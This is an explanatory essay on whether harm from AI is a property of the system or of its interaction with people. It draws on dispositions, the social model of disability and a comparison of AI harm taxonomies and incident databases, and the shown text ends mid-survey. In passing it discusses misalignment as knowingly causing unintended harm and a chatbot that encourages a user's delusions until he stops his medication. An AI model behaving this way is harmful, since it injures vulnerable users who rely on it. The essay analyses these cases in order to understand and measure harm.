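# Is Harm from AI a Property of the System or of the Interaction?

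## What does it mean to say that AI harm lies in the system or in the interaction?

An AI harm is an injury or loss that someone suffers because of an artificial intelligence system. For example, a patient might follow bad medical advice from a chatbot, or a bank's software might turn down a borrower who would have repaid. Researchers, regulators and courts disagree about where to look for the harm. Some treat it as a defect in the system, so they put questions to the system and count the bad answers. Others look at the interaction between the system and a particular person, because an answer that helps one person can hurt another. The disagreement affects which tests developers run before they release a product and which cases end up in public databases of AI accidents. It also affects what people think an AI system should serve, such as its user's instructions, welfare or freedom.

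### Models, systems and people

People use "the AI" to mean several different things. A *model* is the trained network itself, while a *system* also includes the instructions, tools, interface and safeguards that make the model a usable product. GPT-5, for example, is a model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the line between the two terms is often unclear. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture, and that a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and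 outputs.

Failing to distinguish harm in the system from harm in the interaction can leave part of a problem unsolved. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, the model it ran on at the time. The ban ended after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. But Sun and colleagues point out that the data may already have become part of the model, which the disclosures did not change.

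An *output* is what a system produces or does, such as a text, an image, a decision or an action. An *outcome* is what then happens to a person. Suppose a chatbot gives the same sentence recommending a common painkiller to two people with headaches, one of whom has kidney disease and has not mentioned it. One person's headache goes away, and the other may end up in hospital. The outcomes differ because of the *interaction*, which is the exchange between a system and a particular person in particular circumstances, including what each contributes (here, one user left out a fact). An *affected person* is anyone whose life a system changes, whether or not they use it, such as the borrower whom the bank's software turned down.

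### Hazard, risk and harm

The terms for danger come mostly from product safety. OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, defines a *hazard* as "a potential source of harm". Bengio and colleagues define *risk* as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, as does *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act. *Harm* is the damage itself. A bottle of bleach under the sink is a hazard in any house, the risk is greater in a house with toddlers, and harm occurs only if someone drinks the bleach.

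Writers on AI often confuse risks with harms. *Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025) notes that a Microsoft taxonomy lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although a bad fail-safe may never hurt anyone. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* classifies actual harms as "AI incidents" and potential ones as "AI hazards". *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a framework for recording cases, defines AI harm more broadly to include cases where no harm occurred but one reasonably could have, though it labels those separately.

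Harm often goes undefined. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues has entries for hazard, risk and safety, but none for harm. Some definitions are much wider than others. The first edition of a safety guide from ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies, limited harm to physical injury and damage to health or property. Hoffmann and Frase also include intangible harms such as psychological suffering and loss of trust. Most of these definitions imply a comparison without stating it. To harm someone is, roughly, to leave them worse off than they were before, or than they would otherwise have been, and that earlier or alternative situation is the *baseline*. For example, mediocre medical advice from a chatbot looks like a harm if the baseline is a good doctor's advice, but like a benefit if the baseline is no advice.

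Makers of medical devices recognise a further step between hazard and harm. Their standard calls it a "hazardous situation", a circumstance in which people are exposed to the hazard. *Hazard and hazardous situation*, a guide to the standard from the Johner Institute, a consultancy, says that wrong information on a display cannot injure anyone directly, but only as one link in a chain of causes. Most of what chatbots produce is information, so a person has to believe or act on a great deal of AI output before it causes harm. For example, a wrong dose on a screen hurts nobody until someone takes it. Some content does hurt on sight, and Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a child who comes across a violent video.

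### What kind of property is "harmful"?

A thing has its *intrinsic* properties purely because of the way it is. Mass is the usual example. Weight is extrinsic because it depends on gravity, so the same hammer weighs less on the moon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) describes a test from the philosopher David Lewis. Perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties wherever they are, but their extrinsic properties can differ if their surroundings do.

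Fragility is a *disposition*. *The Metaphysics of Dispositions* (McKitrick, 1999) distinguishes a disposition (fragility) from its manifestation (shattering) and from the circumstance that triggers the manifestation (striking). A glass can be fragile for years without cracking.

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker noticed that a key can lose its power to open a particular front door even if the key itself doesn't change, because the owner can change the lock. Such a property is *relational*, meaning that it depends on something outside the thing that has it.

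If "harmful" means "does harm", it fails the duplicate test, because one copy of a system can do harm while an exact copy does none. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that jokes about death to a user who, unknown to the system, is at a funeral. An exact copy could tell the same joke to someone on a bus and get a laugh. The paper calls the funeral an "extrinsic" reason for the harm. "Intrinsic" reasons are factors present in the system or its training, such as a part of a loan model that marks applicants down for belonging to a minority. The paper therefore treats misalignment, where a system knowingly causes harm that its developers did not intend, as a property of the system, and holds that examining the model is enough to find it, at least for specific inputs. For misuse, mistakes and the slower harms that come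 from the structure of society, according to the paper, evaluators must also look at the setting. Even for misalignment, though, "intrinsic" describes the reason for the harm, while the harm itself, such as an applicant being refused a loan, occurs outside the system.

If "harmful" means "tends to do harm", harmfulness looks much more like fragility. Bengio and colleagues define safety as the property of "being unlikely to cause harm", which is a disposition. Many safety tests are like striking a glass to see whether it breaks, in that testers set up a situation and watch what the system does. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) says that researchers have to measure "propensities", or behavioural tendencies, because they do not yet understand the insides of models well enough to judge safety from them.

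The comparison with glass also helps explain safeguards. A glass wrapped in packing material will survive a knock, but philosophers disagree about whether it is still fragile, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006). Many think the packing only masks the fragility, while others think the wrapped glass is disposed to break only when struck without the packing. With AI, the puzzle mostly goes away once people specify whether they are describing the model or the system around it. A model may be disposed to write instructions for a bomb even though the system, which has a filter, is not, and removing the filter does not change the model.

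Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, argue that some harms lie in an output's effect on the user and cannot be identified from its content. For example, detecting manipulative language in a reply does not show whether it changed the user's decision. This makes the harm seem relational, like the power of Shoemaker's key to open a particular door. A standard reply is that the key never loses its power to open locks *of that type*. Similarly, a chatbot could have a stable tendency to manipulate people of a certain type, whether or not it ever meets one. McKitrick thinks that this sort of reply fails in general and that some dispositions depend on surroundings. One of her examples is a house's vulnerability to floods, which increases when someone removes the levee upstream. Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*,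 objects that a thing would keep its dispositions even in a world that contained nothing else.

Discussing AI harm doesn't require settling that dispute. Doing harm is relational because it takes two parties. A tendency to do harm can be a disposition of the system, but fully describing it requires mentioning the people and circumstances that trigger it. How much these conditions matter varies widely. Cyanide harms practically everyone who swallows enough of it, so people call it a poison without stating the conditions. Peanuts are safe for most people but can kill those with a severe allergy. Much of the argument about AI harm is over which of these a given system resembles. A model that writes working malware for anyone who asks is probably closer to cyanide. A chatbot that agrees with whatever its user says may be closer to peanuts, since it irritates most people but is dangerous to someone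 with delusions.

### Four questions

"The harm lies in the system" can be an answer to any of four questions:

1. What does the harm consist in?
2. What caused it?
3. Who must answer for it?
4. What should testers measure?

People easily confuse these questions, but answering one does not settle the others. A broken arm consists in the state of the arm, whatever broke it. Similarly, someone can hold that all harm consists in what happens to people and also that a software fault caused a particular harm. Harm also usually has several causes, just as a glass can break both because it was fragile and because someone dropped it.

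Identifying the cause of a harm also doesn't settle who is responsible for it. Hoffmann and Frase recount how the Dutch tax authority used a risk-prediction system that led it to wrongly accuse thousands of families of child-benefit fraud, putting many of them into debt. The system's predictions were among the causes, but software cannot repay a family, and officials had chosen to use the system and to stop the payments. In another case, a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court placed the fault with the developer of the system rather than the developer of the underlying model, because components of the system had drawn out the behaviour. The ruling addressed cause and responsibility but left open whether any user was worse off.

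How to measure harm is a separate question, though it is the one people most often take to follow from the others. Even if harm consists in what happens to people, testers need not always study people, just as doctors who care about strokes measure blood pressure. Ibrahim and colleagues insist that only evidence about people can establish these harms, but they accept that once experiments have linked a pattern in a model's behaviour to an effect on people, testers can look for the pattern alone, cheaply and without human subjects. Conversely, a fault may lie in the model but show up so rarely that developers learn of it only from users.

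### A benefits office

There are three main candidates for what to measure: outputs, outcomes and real freedoms. An invented example shows how far apart they can be.

A benefits office with 100 claimants replaces its telephone line with a chatbot. An auditor finds that 97% of the chatbot's answers are correct, and the number of people who claim successfully rises from 70 to 75. Twelve people used to claim by telephone on their own, and all of them got their money. Some of them have poor sight and others have never used a computer, so all twelve can now claim only if a relative does it for them. Nine still get their money, but three do not.

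| Successful claims | Telephone | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The twelve | 12 | 9 |
| The other 88 | 58 | 66 |
| All 100 | 70 | 75 |

The chatbot does well when judged by its outputs. Three answers in a hundred are wrong, and the office can work on those. But correcting every wrong answer might do nothing for the twelve, because without help they never get as far as asking a question.

Judged by outcomes, the change is a net gain of five successful claims. An analyst who breaks down the total will also see that the twelve lost three claims while everyone else gained eight, so outcome figures can reveal who lost. But they show no change for the nine, who were paid both before and after.

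The third measure is capability, an idea from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. It means what people are really able to do if they choose. By this measure all twelve have lost something, because they could claim by themselves and now cannot. The nine depend on a relative's goodwill and have to show that relative their finances. Lost privacy could also be counted as an outcome, as could a quarrel with a niece over a bank statement. But even if every relative were discreet and always had time, and no quarrel ever happened, the nine still could not claim alone. How much this should weigh against eight extra successful claims is a separate question, and some of the people who made those claims may have gained a capability too, if they could never ring during office hours.

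The twelve may not have suffered an *AI* harm at all. Hoffmann and Frase require that the AI's own functioning be linked to the harm, and that the harm would not have happened without it. An ordinary web form would have shut out most of the same people. The same chatbot, still giving 97% correct answers, would not have harmed the twelve if the office had kept its telephone line open.

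## What does the dispute over the social model of disability teach about where harm lies?

Some of the twelve claimants in the benefits office example have poor sight. Are they unable to claim by themselves because of their eyes or because of the office? Disability activists and scholars have argued about questions like this since the 1970s. Many of their arguments also apply to AI, but the comparison fails if the AI system is given the wrong role in it.

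### The medical model and the social model

The *medical model* traces the disadvantages of disabled people to their bodies and minds. ("Model" here means a way of explaining disability, not a trained network.) On this view, a woman who uses a wheelchair can't get to an upstairs office because her legs don't work, so the obvious response is to treat her legs or, if that fails, compensate her. Few people defend it outright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* notes that health professionals and philosophers more often adopt parts of it without thinking, when they overlook how a person's surroundings contribute.

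The best-known alternative came from the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS), a British organisation of disabled people. In November 1975 its members met the Disability Alliance, a federation that campaigned for a state income for disabled people. Their *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1976) records the argument. "It is society which disables physically impaired people," the UPIAS members said. They defined *impairment* as a missing limb or part of one, or a limb, organ or bodily mechanism that doesn't work properly. By *disability* they meant the disadvantage that people with impairments suffer because society takes little or no account of them. In these terms, the woman's paralysis is an impairment, and her exclusion from the office is a disability caused by the building.

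UPIAS insisted on getting the cause right because its members thought the Alliance was campaigning for the wrong thing. They argued that disabled people were poor mainly because the organisation of work, schooling, housing and transport kept them out of ordinary jobs. State incomes would relieve their poverty but not end their exclusion. They pointed out that people who wear glasses for mildly poor sight are no poorer than their neighbours, since society doesn't exclude them as it excludes blind people. They also thought that modern technology had made it possible to employ even people with very severe impairments, so their impairments no longer made exclusion unavoidable.

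The sociologist Mike Oliver later named this approach the *social model*. According to Barnes and Mercer's *Theorising and Researching Disability from a Social Model Perspective* (2004), Oliver and Vic Finkelstein, a key architect of the UPIAS document, saw it as an aid to understanding and not as a complete theory.

The UPIAS statement contains two ideas about how society disables people. One is that people with impairments are a minority whom others stigmatise and exclude, as when an employer refuses to interview deaf people. The other is that human bodies and minds vary, and some people don't fit surroundings built for other people. For example, an employer who makes every announcement by loudspeaker may leave deaf people out without having anything against them. Exclusion is usually addressed with laws against discrimination and a mismatch with redesign, but the two problems often occur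 together because prejudice can be the reason nobody bothered to redesign anything.

AI can disadvantage people through prejudice or through mismatch. A hiring tool trained on prejudiced managers' decisions may exclude minority applicants, while a voice assistant that can't recognize the speech of a person with a stammer is mismatched to that person. A search for prejudice could easily miss the second problem, because it can arise without anyone wishing that person harm.

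### Disability as an interaction

Official definitions of disability now tend to mention both the body and the surroundings. In its 2001 classification of functioning and disability, the World Health Organization describes disability as a "dynamic interaction between health conditions and environmental and personal factors". The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, similarly describes it as the result of an interaction between people with impairments and the barriers, in attitudes and surroundings, that keep them from taking part in society on equal terms.

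Writers disagree about whether the interactional view, that disadvantage comes from a personal trait combined with a social setting, is the social model or a rival to it. Samaha (2007), in *What Good Is the Social Model of Disability?*, treats the two as the same. Barnes (2003) separates the "inter-relational" account from the more radical social model. The blogger Scott Alexander complains in *Contra the Social Model of Disability* that universities and charities teach the radical version, while everyone he challenges about it says they mean the interactional one. A reply on an internet forum, *Contra Contra the Social Model of Disability*, describes the social model as close to "interactionism with a moral thrust".

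The woman could reach the office if she could walk or if the building had a lift, so her paralysis and the lack of a lift are both necessary for her exclusion. Someone who calls the building "the cause" is choosing one of the two, usually on the moral judgment that it is the one that ought to change. Calling the cause an "interaction" singles out neither, which is more accurate but also easier to abuse.

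Barnes and Mercer object that the WHO scheme still starts from the individual and offers no effective tools for assessing how far buildings or government policies disable people. If so, people who use the scheme will probably go on measuring bodies, because they know how to. A "biopsychosocial" model, which combines biological, psychological and social causes, can attract the same suspicion. The sociologist Tom Shakespeare and two colleagues titled their 2017 paper on one such model "Blaming the victim, all over again".

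### Does the impairment itself do harm?

The most common objection to the social model is that impairments can hurt or limit people whatever society does. Shakespeare and Watson (2001) made the model's treatment of impairment one of their main criticisms and argued for moving beyond the British version of the model. Terzi (2004) argued that attributing disability wholly to society gives a partial and somewhat flawed picture, though she valued the model as a moral reminder about inclusion. Someone whose damaged spine causes constant pain would still be in pain in a city with no stairs. Alexander gives the example of a blind person alone on a desert island, who is worse off than a sighted person would be there, though there is no society to blame.

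The philosopher Jonas-Sébastien Beaudry replies that this criticism is misplaced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that the British social model reserves the word "disability" for exclusion and oppression, without denying that impairments matter. On that reading, the blind islander has a serious impairment but no disability. This fits the 1976 text, in which UPIAS described disability as something "imposed on top of our impairments".

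The reply works, but only by making the claim true by definition. If "disability" means the disadvantage that society causes, then society causes disability by definition, and we still don't know how much of a particular person's trouble society is causing. People can make the same move in arguments about AI. Someone who defines AI harm as harm that arises in the interaction has guaranteed that nobody will find it by testing a system alone, without having learned anything about chatbots.

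Most defenders of the social model make a more substantial claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013), they accept that impairments can be painful and limiting, but hold that exclusion does far more damage and that a hostile environment makes the effects of an impairment much worse. Their claim could be true of only some impairments. It seems more plausible for deafness than for fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain and unpredictable exhaustion.

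Alexander's second argument is that failing to fix a disadvantage is different from causing it. If he assaulted a passer-by, he would have caused the assault, and the police would only have failed to prevent it. Similarly, nobody could go to space before spaceships existed, so building ones that only sighted people can pilot took nothing away from blind people.

This dispute is about the baseline, like the one over the benefits office's telephone line. But the spaceship is an unusually easy case because hardly anyone needs to go to space. When most households bought cars, many shops and jobs moved to places that were hard to reach by bus, and people who couldn't drive were worse off even though nobody had cut their bus service. An AI tool could have the same effect on people who can't use it if employers come to expect as much work from them as others produce with it.

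### Can anyone separate the impairment from the barrier?

Critics also doubt that what belongs to the person can be clearly separated from what belongs to society. Edwards, in *The impairment/disability distinction*, rejects three arguments for this view from a book by Shakespeare. Shakespeare writes that there can be no impairment without society. Edwards answers that if human beings lived as lone hunters, one of them could still lack a leg. Shakespeare points out that war and poverty cause many impairments. Edwards agrees, but says that a damaged optic nerve is still a fact about someone's body, even if malnutrition damaged it. Shakespeare also claims that society judges what counts as an impairment. Edwards replies that an impairment can exist before anyone judges it to be one, just as a gold bar under the sand exists before the tide uncovers it.

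The first two answers seem right. The third shows only that the bodily trait exists, which few people would deny, and doesn't explain why some unusual traits count as impairments and others don't. Edwards relies on a WHO definition of impairment as a significant variation from statistical norms, but very tall people also vary significantly from the norm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, people more readily call shortness an impairment, perhaps because it causes more trouble in places built for people of average height. So a trait can belong entirely to the person even when the surroundings determine whether it counts as a defect.

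Other philosophers have tried to avoid a purely biological idea of impairment. Cole (2007), in *The body politic*, replies to Terzi that the social model doesn't go far enough, and that impairment is also political. Livesley (2025), in *Disability as Subordination*, argues that disabled people are those whom others subordinate in the belief that certain bodily features are evidence of a defective body.

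Another version of the objection is that the biological and social causes are too interwoven to separate. Suppose a man with chronic fatigue loses his job, lies awake worrying about money and becomes more tired. It would be silly to ask what percentage of his tiredness is social. Conversations with chatbots can become tangled in the same way, but faster. A user's suspicion about his neighbours shapes the chatbot's reply, the reply feeds the suspicion, and after two hundred messages there may be no sensible way to divide the result between the user and the chatbot.

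But people can often find out what would happen if one side changed, even when they can't divide up the blame. The man's employer could offer him shorter hours and see whether he recovers. Researchers could give similar groups of users two versions of a chatbot, one of which agrees less readily, and compare how the users do. That would show how much the chatbot's agreeableness affects those users. It wouldn't show what share of the harm is "in" the chatbot, and that question may have no answer.

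### Why the cause does not settle the remedy

UPIAS thought that finding the cause of disability would show activists where to direct their efforts. Samaha, a law professor, argues that this doesn't follow. The social model moves causal responsibility from the person to the environment, but it doesn't settle moral responsibility, and by itself it "has essentially no policy implications". Getting from a cause to a policy also requires a view about what people owe each other.

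He mentions a lawsuit over American banknotes, which blind people can't readily tell apart because, unlike many foreign notes, they don't vary in size or texture. A federal court held that the notes violated a disability rights law. This disadvantage clearly comes from the environment, yet one conceivable settlement was to speed up the development of portable electronic banknote readers, which would leave the notes unchanged and give blind people a device to carry. Whether that would be good enough depends on cost, convenience and fairness, and knowing that the notes caused the problem doesn't settle any of these.

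The philosophers David Wasserman and Linda Barclay also deny that the cause of a disadvantage dictates the response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples. A city that spends most of its arts budget on a concert hall instead of a museum disadvantages deaf people. That disadvantage is social in origin but not necessarily unjust, since the museum might have cost far more and deaf people may have other art to enjoy. Conversely, a state plausibly has a duty to help hurricane victims even if it did nothing to worsen the damage. Medical treatment is sometimes the most effective way for a person to escape discrimination.

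Causes still matter on many moral views. A libertarian who thinks people must repair only the damage they do will want to know who caused it, while a utilitarian will care more about which remedy does the most good for its cost. The philosopher Sean Aas argues that if social institutions have caused a disadvantage, it may be unfair and disrespectful to ask disabled people to change themselves instead. Samaha adds that the social model can affect who ought to decide. If a disadvantage comes mostly from buildings and working hours, doctors may not be the best people to consult. Similarly, an engineer who can explain every wrong answer a benefits chatbot gives may know little about why some claimants never reach it.

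In the case of the person with kidney disease who takes a painkiller on a chatbot's advice, the developer could make the chatbot ask about existing illnesses, the manufacturer could print a larger warning on the packet, or a pharmacist could check. Even if the pharmacist's check is the cheapest safeguard, the chatbot's answer may still be a cause of the injury, and the low cost doesn't necessarily mean the pharmacist should pay for the check.

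### Is the AI system the staircase or the body?

There are two ways to apply all this to AI, and they lead to opposite conclusions.

One way to apply the social model to AI is to treat the system as part of the environment, like a staircase. The user or affected person then takes the place of the disabled person. When a voice assistant can't understand a man with a stammer, the equivalent of the medical model is to say that he should speak more clearly. The social model directs attention to the assistant, and to the company that released it without checking whether people like him could use it. Saying that "the harm arises in the interaction" defends the man in this case, because it means that his way of speaking needn't have been a problem.

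The other way is to put the AI system in the place of the impaired body. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user's delusions and he stops taking his medication. The developer might say that the chatbot is harmless to nearly everyone, and that the trouble came from its interaction with a very unusual user. This has the form of a social model argument, with the problem placed in the chatbot's surroundings rather than in the chatbot. But here the surroundings are a sick man, so the same claim about interaction excuses the developer and leaves the user to change, perhaps by reading a warning or taking a course in how to use AI.

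The disability literature supports the first reading. UPIAS blamed "contemporary social organisation", meaning arrangements that people had made and could make differently, and an AI product is one of those. Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues (2022) argue in *Definition drives design* that when an organisation brings a new technology into decisions about disability, the technology becomes part of the environment that disabled people have to deal with. The reasons for not demanding that people change their bodies also don't apply to software. Correcting an impairment can mean pain, disrespect, or the loss of a way of life that someone values. Retraining a chatbot involves nothing like that for its developer, although a few users may miss the old version.

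Bennett and Keyes (2019), in *What is the Point of Fairness?*, show what the first reading adds to ordinary testing. They discuss experimental systems that use facial analysis to diagnose autism in children. A standard fairness check would test whether such a system works as well for girls as for boys, or for black children as for white children, and developers might improve its accuracy with more varied data. But a correct diagnosis can still hurt a child, because of the stigma attached to the label and the harmful therapies that may follow. Examining the system's inputs and outputs won't reveal this harm. Bennett and Keyes argue from earlier research on autism and don't follow any children diagnosed by such a system, so their paper identifies a way harm can occur but doesn't measure how often it does.

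The first reading doesn't require every system to suit everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that full inclusion is impossible, partly because people's needs conflict. Wheelchair users want pavements to slope down to the road, while many blind people rely on the kerb to find where the road begins. A chatbot that took a full medical history before answering any question about headaches would protect a few people and drive away many others. Asking one question about existing illnesses would burden users much less, and failures to make such easy changes are the hardest to excuse.

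The comparison with disability fails in several ways. People can ask what is wrong with software without the insult that question carries when asked about a person. Software, unlike a body, also has designers. Philosophers dispute whether there is any biological standard of normal function for bodies, but a developer chose what to train a system for, so people can ask whether it does that and what the developer should have foreseen.

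So if we treat an AI system as part of the user's environment, we still have reason to inspect it. A surveyor can check a ramp's slope without a wheelchair user present, once someone has found out which slopes wheelchair users can manage. AI developers often lack comparable knowledge about their users.

Unlike a staircase, a chatbot also responds to the person using it, so it can adjust to his needs, but it can adjust to his delusions too. It can also help one person injure another, which a staircase rarely does. Unlike the man with the stammer, someone who gets a model to write malware shouldn't be defended on the ground that the system failed to accommodate him. In cases of misuse, the person to protect is the victim, who may never have touched the system and doesn't need to have any unusual trait, since malware can wipe anyone's computer.

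### How a definition of disability gets into software

Designers can also build one side of the disability dispute into a system without noticing. Newman-Griffis and colleagues show how this happens with two imagined AI tools, one for setting priorities in a patient's healthcare and one for reviewing evidence for disability benefits. They sketch each tool under a medical, a social and a "relational" definition of disability. The relational definition comes from the scholar Alison Kafer and treats disability as something people experience through their relationships, including political ones. For each version, they trace how the definition shapes the tool's scope, the data it uses, its role in the final decision, and how it turns data into a result.

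In the benefits case, all three tools have the same official purpose, which is to find the evidence relevant to a claim.

| Definition of disability | Main data | What the tool looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Medical records, application forms, commissioned expert assessments | Impairments that match the legal criteria |
| Social | Assessments of daily activity, sensors in the home and surroundings, medical records, claimants' own reports | Barriers to work and daily life |
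| Relational | Records from health and social services, social workers' assessments, claimants' reports of the support they have | Gaps in resources and support |

The tools can classify the same person differently. Newman-Griffis and colleagues describe someone diagnosed with chronic pain who meets the medical criteria but faces few obstacles with the right medication and support. They contrast this person with someone whose severe arthritis is very disabling in places that require a lot of moving about, but who has no diagnosis that meets the official definition.

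The available data can determine whether a tool follows the medical or the social model before anyone has discussed the choice. If an agency records missing kerb ramps only in the neighbourhoods of people who already receive benefits, a tool can't use that information to judge a first claim. If physiotherapy records sort patients by how much treatment a clinician thinks they need, a tool trained to predict those categories will learn the clinician's view of what matters. An agency with only medical files can't build a tool based on the social model until it collects other data. That may mean putting sensors in people's homes to look for barriers, and some claimants would reasonably prefer a form.

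Newman-Griffis and colleagues didn't build these tools or count how many claimants each would turn down, so their argument shows that a definition can change a system's results but not by how much. It also reveals a weakness in testing for accuracy. If an agency built the medical version and checked it against experts who apply the same medical criteria, the tool could agree with the experts in every case and the person with arthritis would still get nothing.

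## What do existing AI harm taxonomies count?

A *harm taxonomy* sorts the harms of AI into named kinds so that people can find and count them. Its definition of harm affects which victims appear in the statistics. Some taxonomies count bad experiences, some count events, and some count risks that have not yet harmed anyone. They also differ on who or what can be a victim and how closely the AI has to be involved.

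### Kinds of experience

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, define harms as "adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation in the world". They built their taxonomy from other people's research. A search of a computing database for terms such as "algorithmic harm" gave them 85 articles, and following up citations and searching the publications of relevant organisations added 125 more works. After exclusions they had 172, and they grouped the harms described there into five kinds:

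- *Representational harms* reinforce unjust beliefs about social groups, as when an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns a disproportionate number of Black women.
- *Allocative harms* deprive people of opportunities or resources, as when advertisers use race to decide who sees an advert for a flat.
- *Quality-of-service harms* occur when a system works worse for some groups. One study of speech recognition found that it got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.
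- *Interpersonal harms* damage relations between people, or a person's health, privacy or control over their life. An example is a man who follows his former partner through her car's app.
- *Social system harms* affect whole societies, such as the spread of false information or damage to the environment.

By this definition, harm happens in people's lives, but the five kinds don't all fit it equally well. A researcher can find a stereotype in search results, or calculate error rates from recordings, without asking whether anyone had a bad experience. Social system harms needn't come from any single incident, as Shelby and colleagues point out, so there may be no particular experience to identify.

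The taxonomy also has no test for whether a system caused a harm. Shelby and colleagues hold that harms arise from technology together with existing inequalities, and they want to help developers anticipate harms. A broad list is useful for that purpose but less useful for counting, because one case can fall under several kinds and the list includes only harms that scholars had written about. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the work of community campaigners.

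### Events with an AI in them

The framework by Hoffmann and Frase, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, counts a harm only if it is directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. The victim can be "a person, place, or thing", so a wrecked car qualifies. The stricter coding rules in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, exclude inanimate objects, so the victim would have to be the car's owner.

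The condition of a direct link mainly excludes cases where an AI happened to be present. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase don't count this as AI harm, since the train's AI had nothing to do with the crash. They do count the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018, because the car's AI was bad at recognising people who cross the road away from a crossing. The AI doesn't have to be the only cause or to malfunction. Pornographic deepfakes count even though the software that makes them does exactly what its user wants.

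The framework also needs a definition of AI, and that definition can exclude serious harms. For decades, hospitals used a formula for estimating kidney function that adjusted for race and so underestimated the risk to Black patients. It probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people. Hoffmann and Frase exclude it because a fixed formula isn't AI by their definition, although a patient who got treatment too late was harmed just as much whether or not the formula counts as AI.

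People using the framework agree most readily about injuries, deaths and lost money. They find intangible harms, such as distress, much harder to judge. In one case, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and viewers missed much of the match. Some people would call that a disappointment, while others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional harm.

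### Risks on paper and incidents in the news

Two resources from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have similar names but count different things. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects risks that other documents describe. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the repository sorts these risks by cause (who or what brings the risk about, whether on purpose, and when) and by subject, with seven domains and 24 subdomains. It can include a risk that has never harmed anyone, so the number of entries on a subject shows how much researchers write about it.

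The other resource, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, rates incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports. A language model reads the reports on each incident and rates the severity of harm in 13 categories, on a five-level scale from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". The tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* takes ten of the categories from CSET's work and adds psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation.

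The tracker requires a looser link to AI than CSET does. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyses a ten-category version of the data, describes separate ratings for direct harms, indirect harms and harms inferred from the reports. "Negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of a given type, so a low rating can mean either that little or no such harm occurred or that it wasn't reported.

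The tracker's makers warn that rating one incident at a time misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. Suppose a thousand firms each lose a translator and decide not to hire another. No single decision is likely to make the news, but together they could leave many translators without work.

### Three layers of context

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, sort risks into six areas, including misinformation, malicious use and harms to human autonomy. They also sort tests into three layers by how much of the system's surroundings they include.

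The first layer is the system's abilities and technical parts. (Weidinger and colleagues call it "capability", in a different sense from Sen's.) The second, human interaction, covers what happens to people who use the system or come across its outputs. The third, systemic impact, covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

They use misinformation as an example. Testers at the first layer can measure how often a system produces false statements. Whether anyone believes those statements depends on the reader, the setting and whether the product labels them as AI-generated, so testers have to study people. Whether false statements damage public trust in the news depends on factors such as the strength of fact-checking institutions, and testers can't learn about those from experiments on individual readers. Some harms are also too small to detect in any one person but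 large when added up across a population.

The same risk can therefore appear at all three layers, and a team that doesn't find it at one layer can't assume it is absent from the others. Weidinger and colleagues collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to October 2023. Most were at the first layer. Even the areas with many tests had large gaps: of 83 evaluations of representational harm, 60 covered only text. Ibrahim and colleagues add that when tests did involve human subjects or conversations of several turns, testers usually played attackers trying to make the system misbehave. Such tests provide little evidence about ordinary users, such as someone who asks for advice every evening.

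The schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | What it counts | Who or what can be harmed | Required link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues | Kinds of bad experience described in research | People, communities, societies | Harm arises from the system and social conditions together; no causal test |
| Hoffmann and Frase | Events, and situations that could have caused harm | Any person, place or thing | The harm would not have happened without the AI's behaviour |
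| Slattery and colleagues | Risks described in documents | Anyone, but nobody need have suffered yet | Whatever the document proposes |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Reported incidents, rated by severity | Whoever or whatever the reports mention | Direct, indirect or inferred |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Risks, tested at three layers | Users, other people, society, the environment | Depends on the layer |

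### What do researchers measure?

A taxonomy can list a harm that nobody measures. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviews measures of whether AI systems meet eleven ethical principles, such as fairness, privacy, dignity, and freedom and autonomy. The researchers searched two large collections of computing papers published from 2017 to August 2023, followed citations and asked experts for suggestions. At least two researchers screened each paper, which left 257 papers containing 791 measures.

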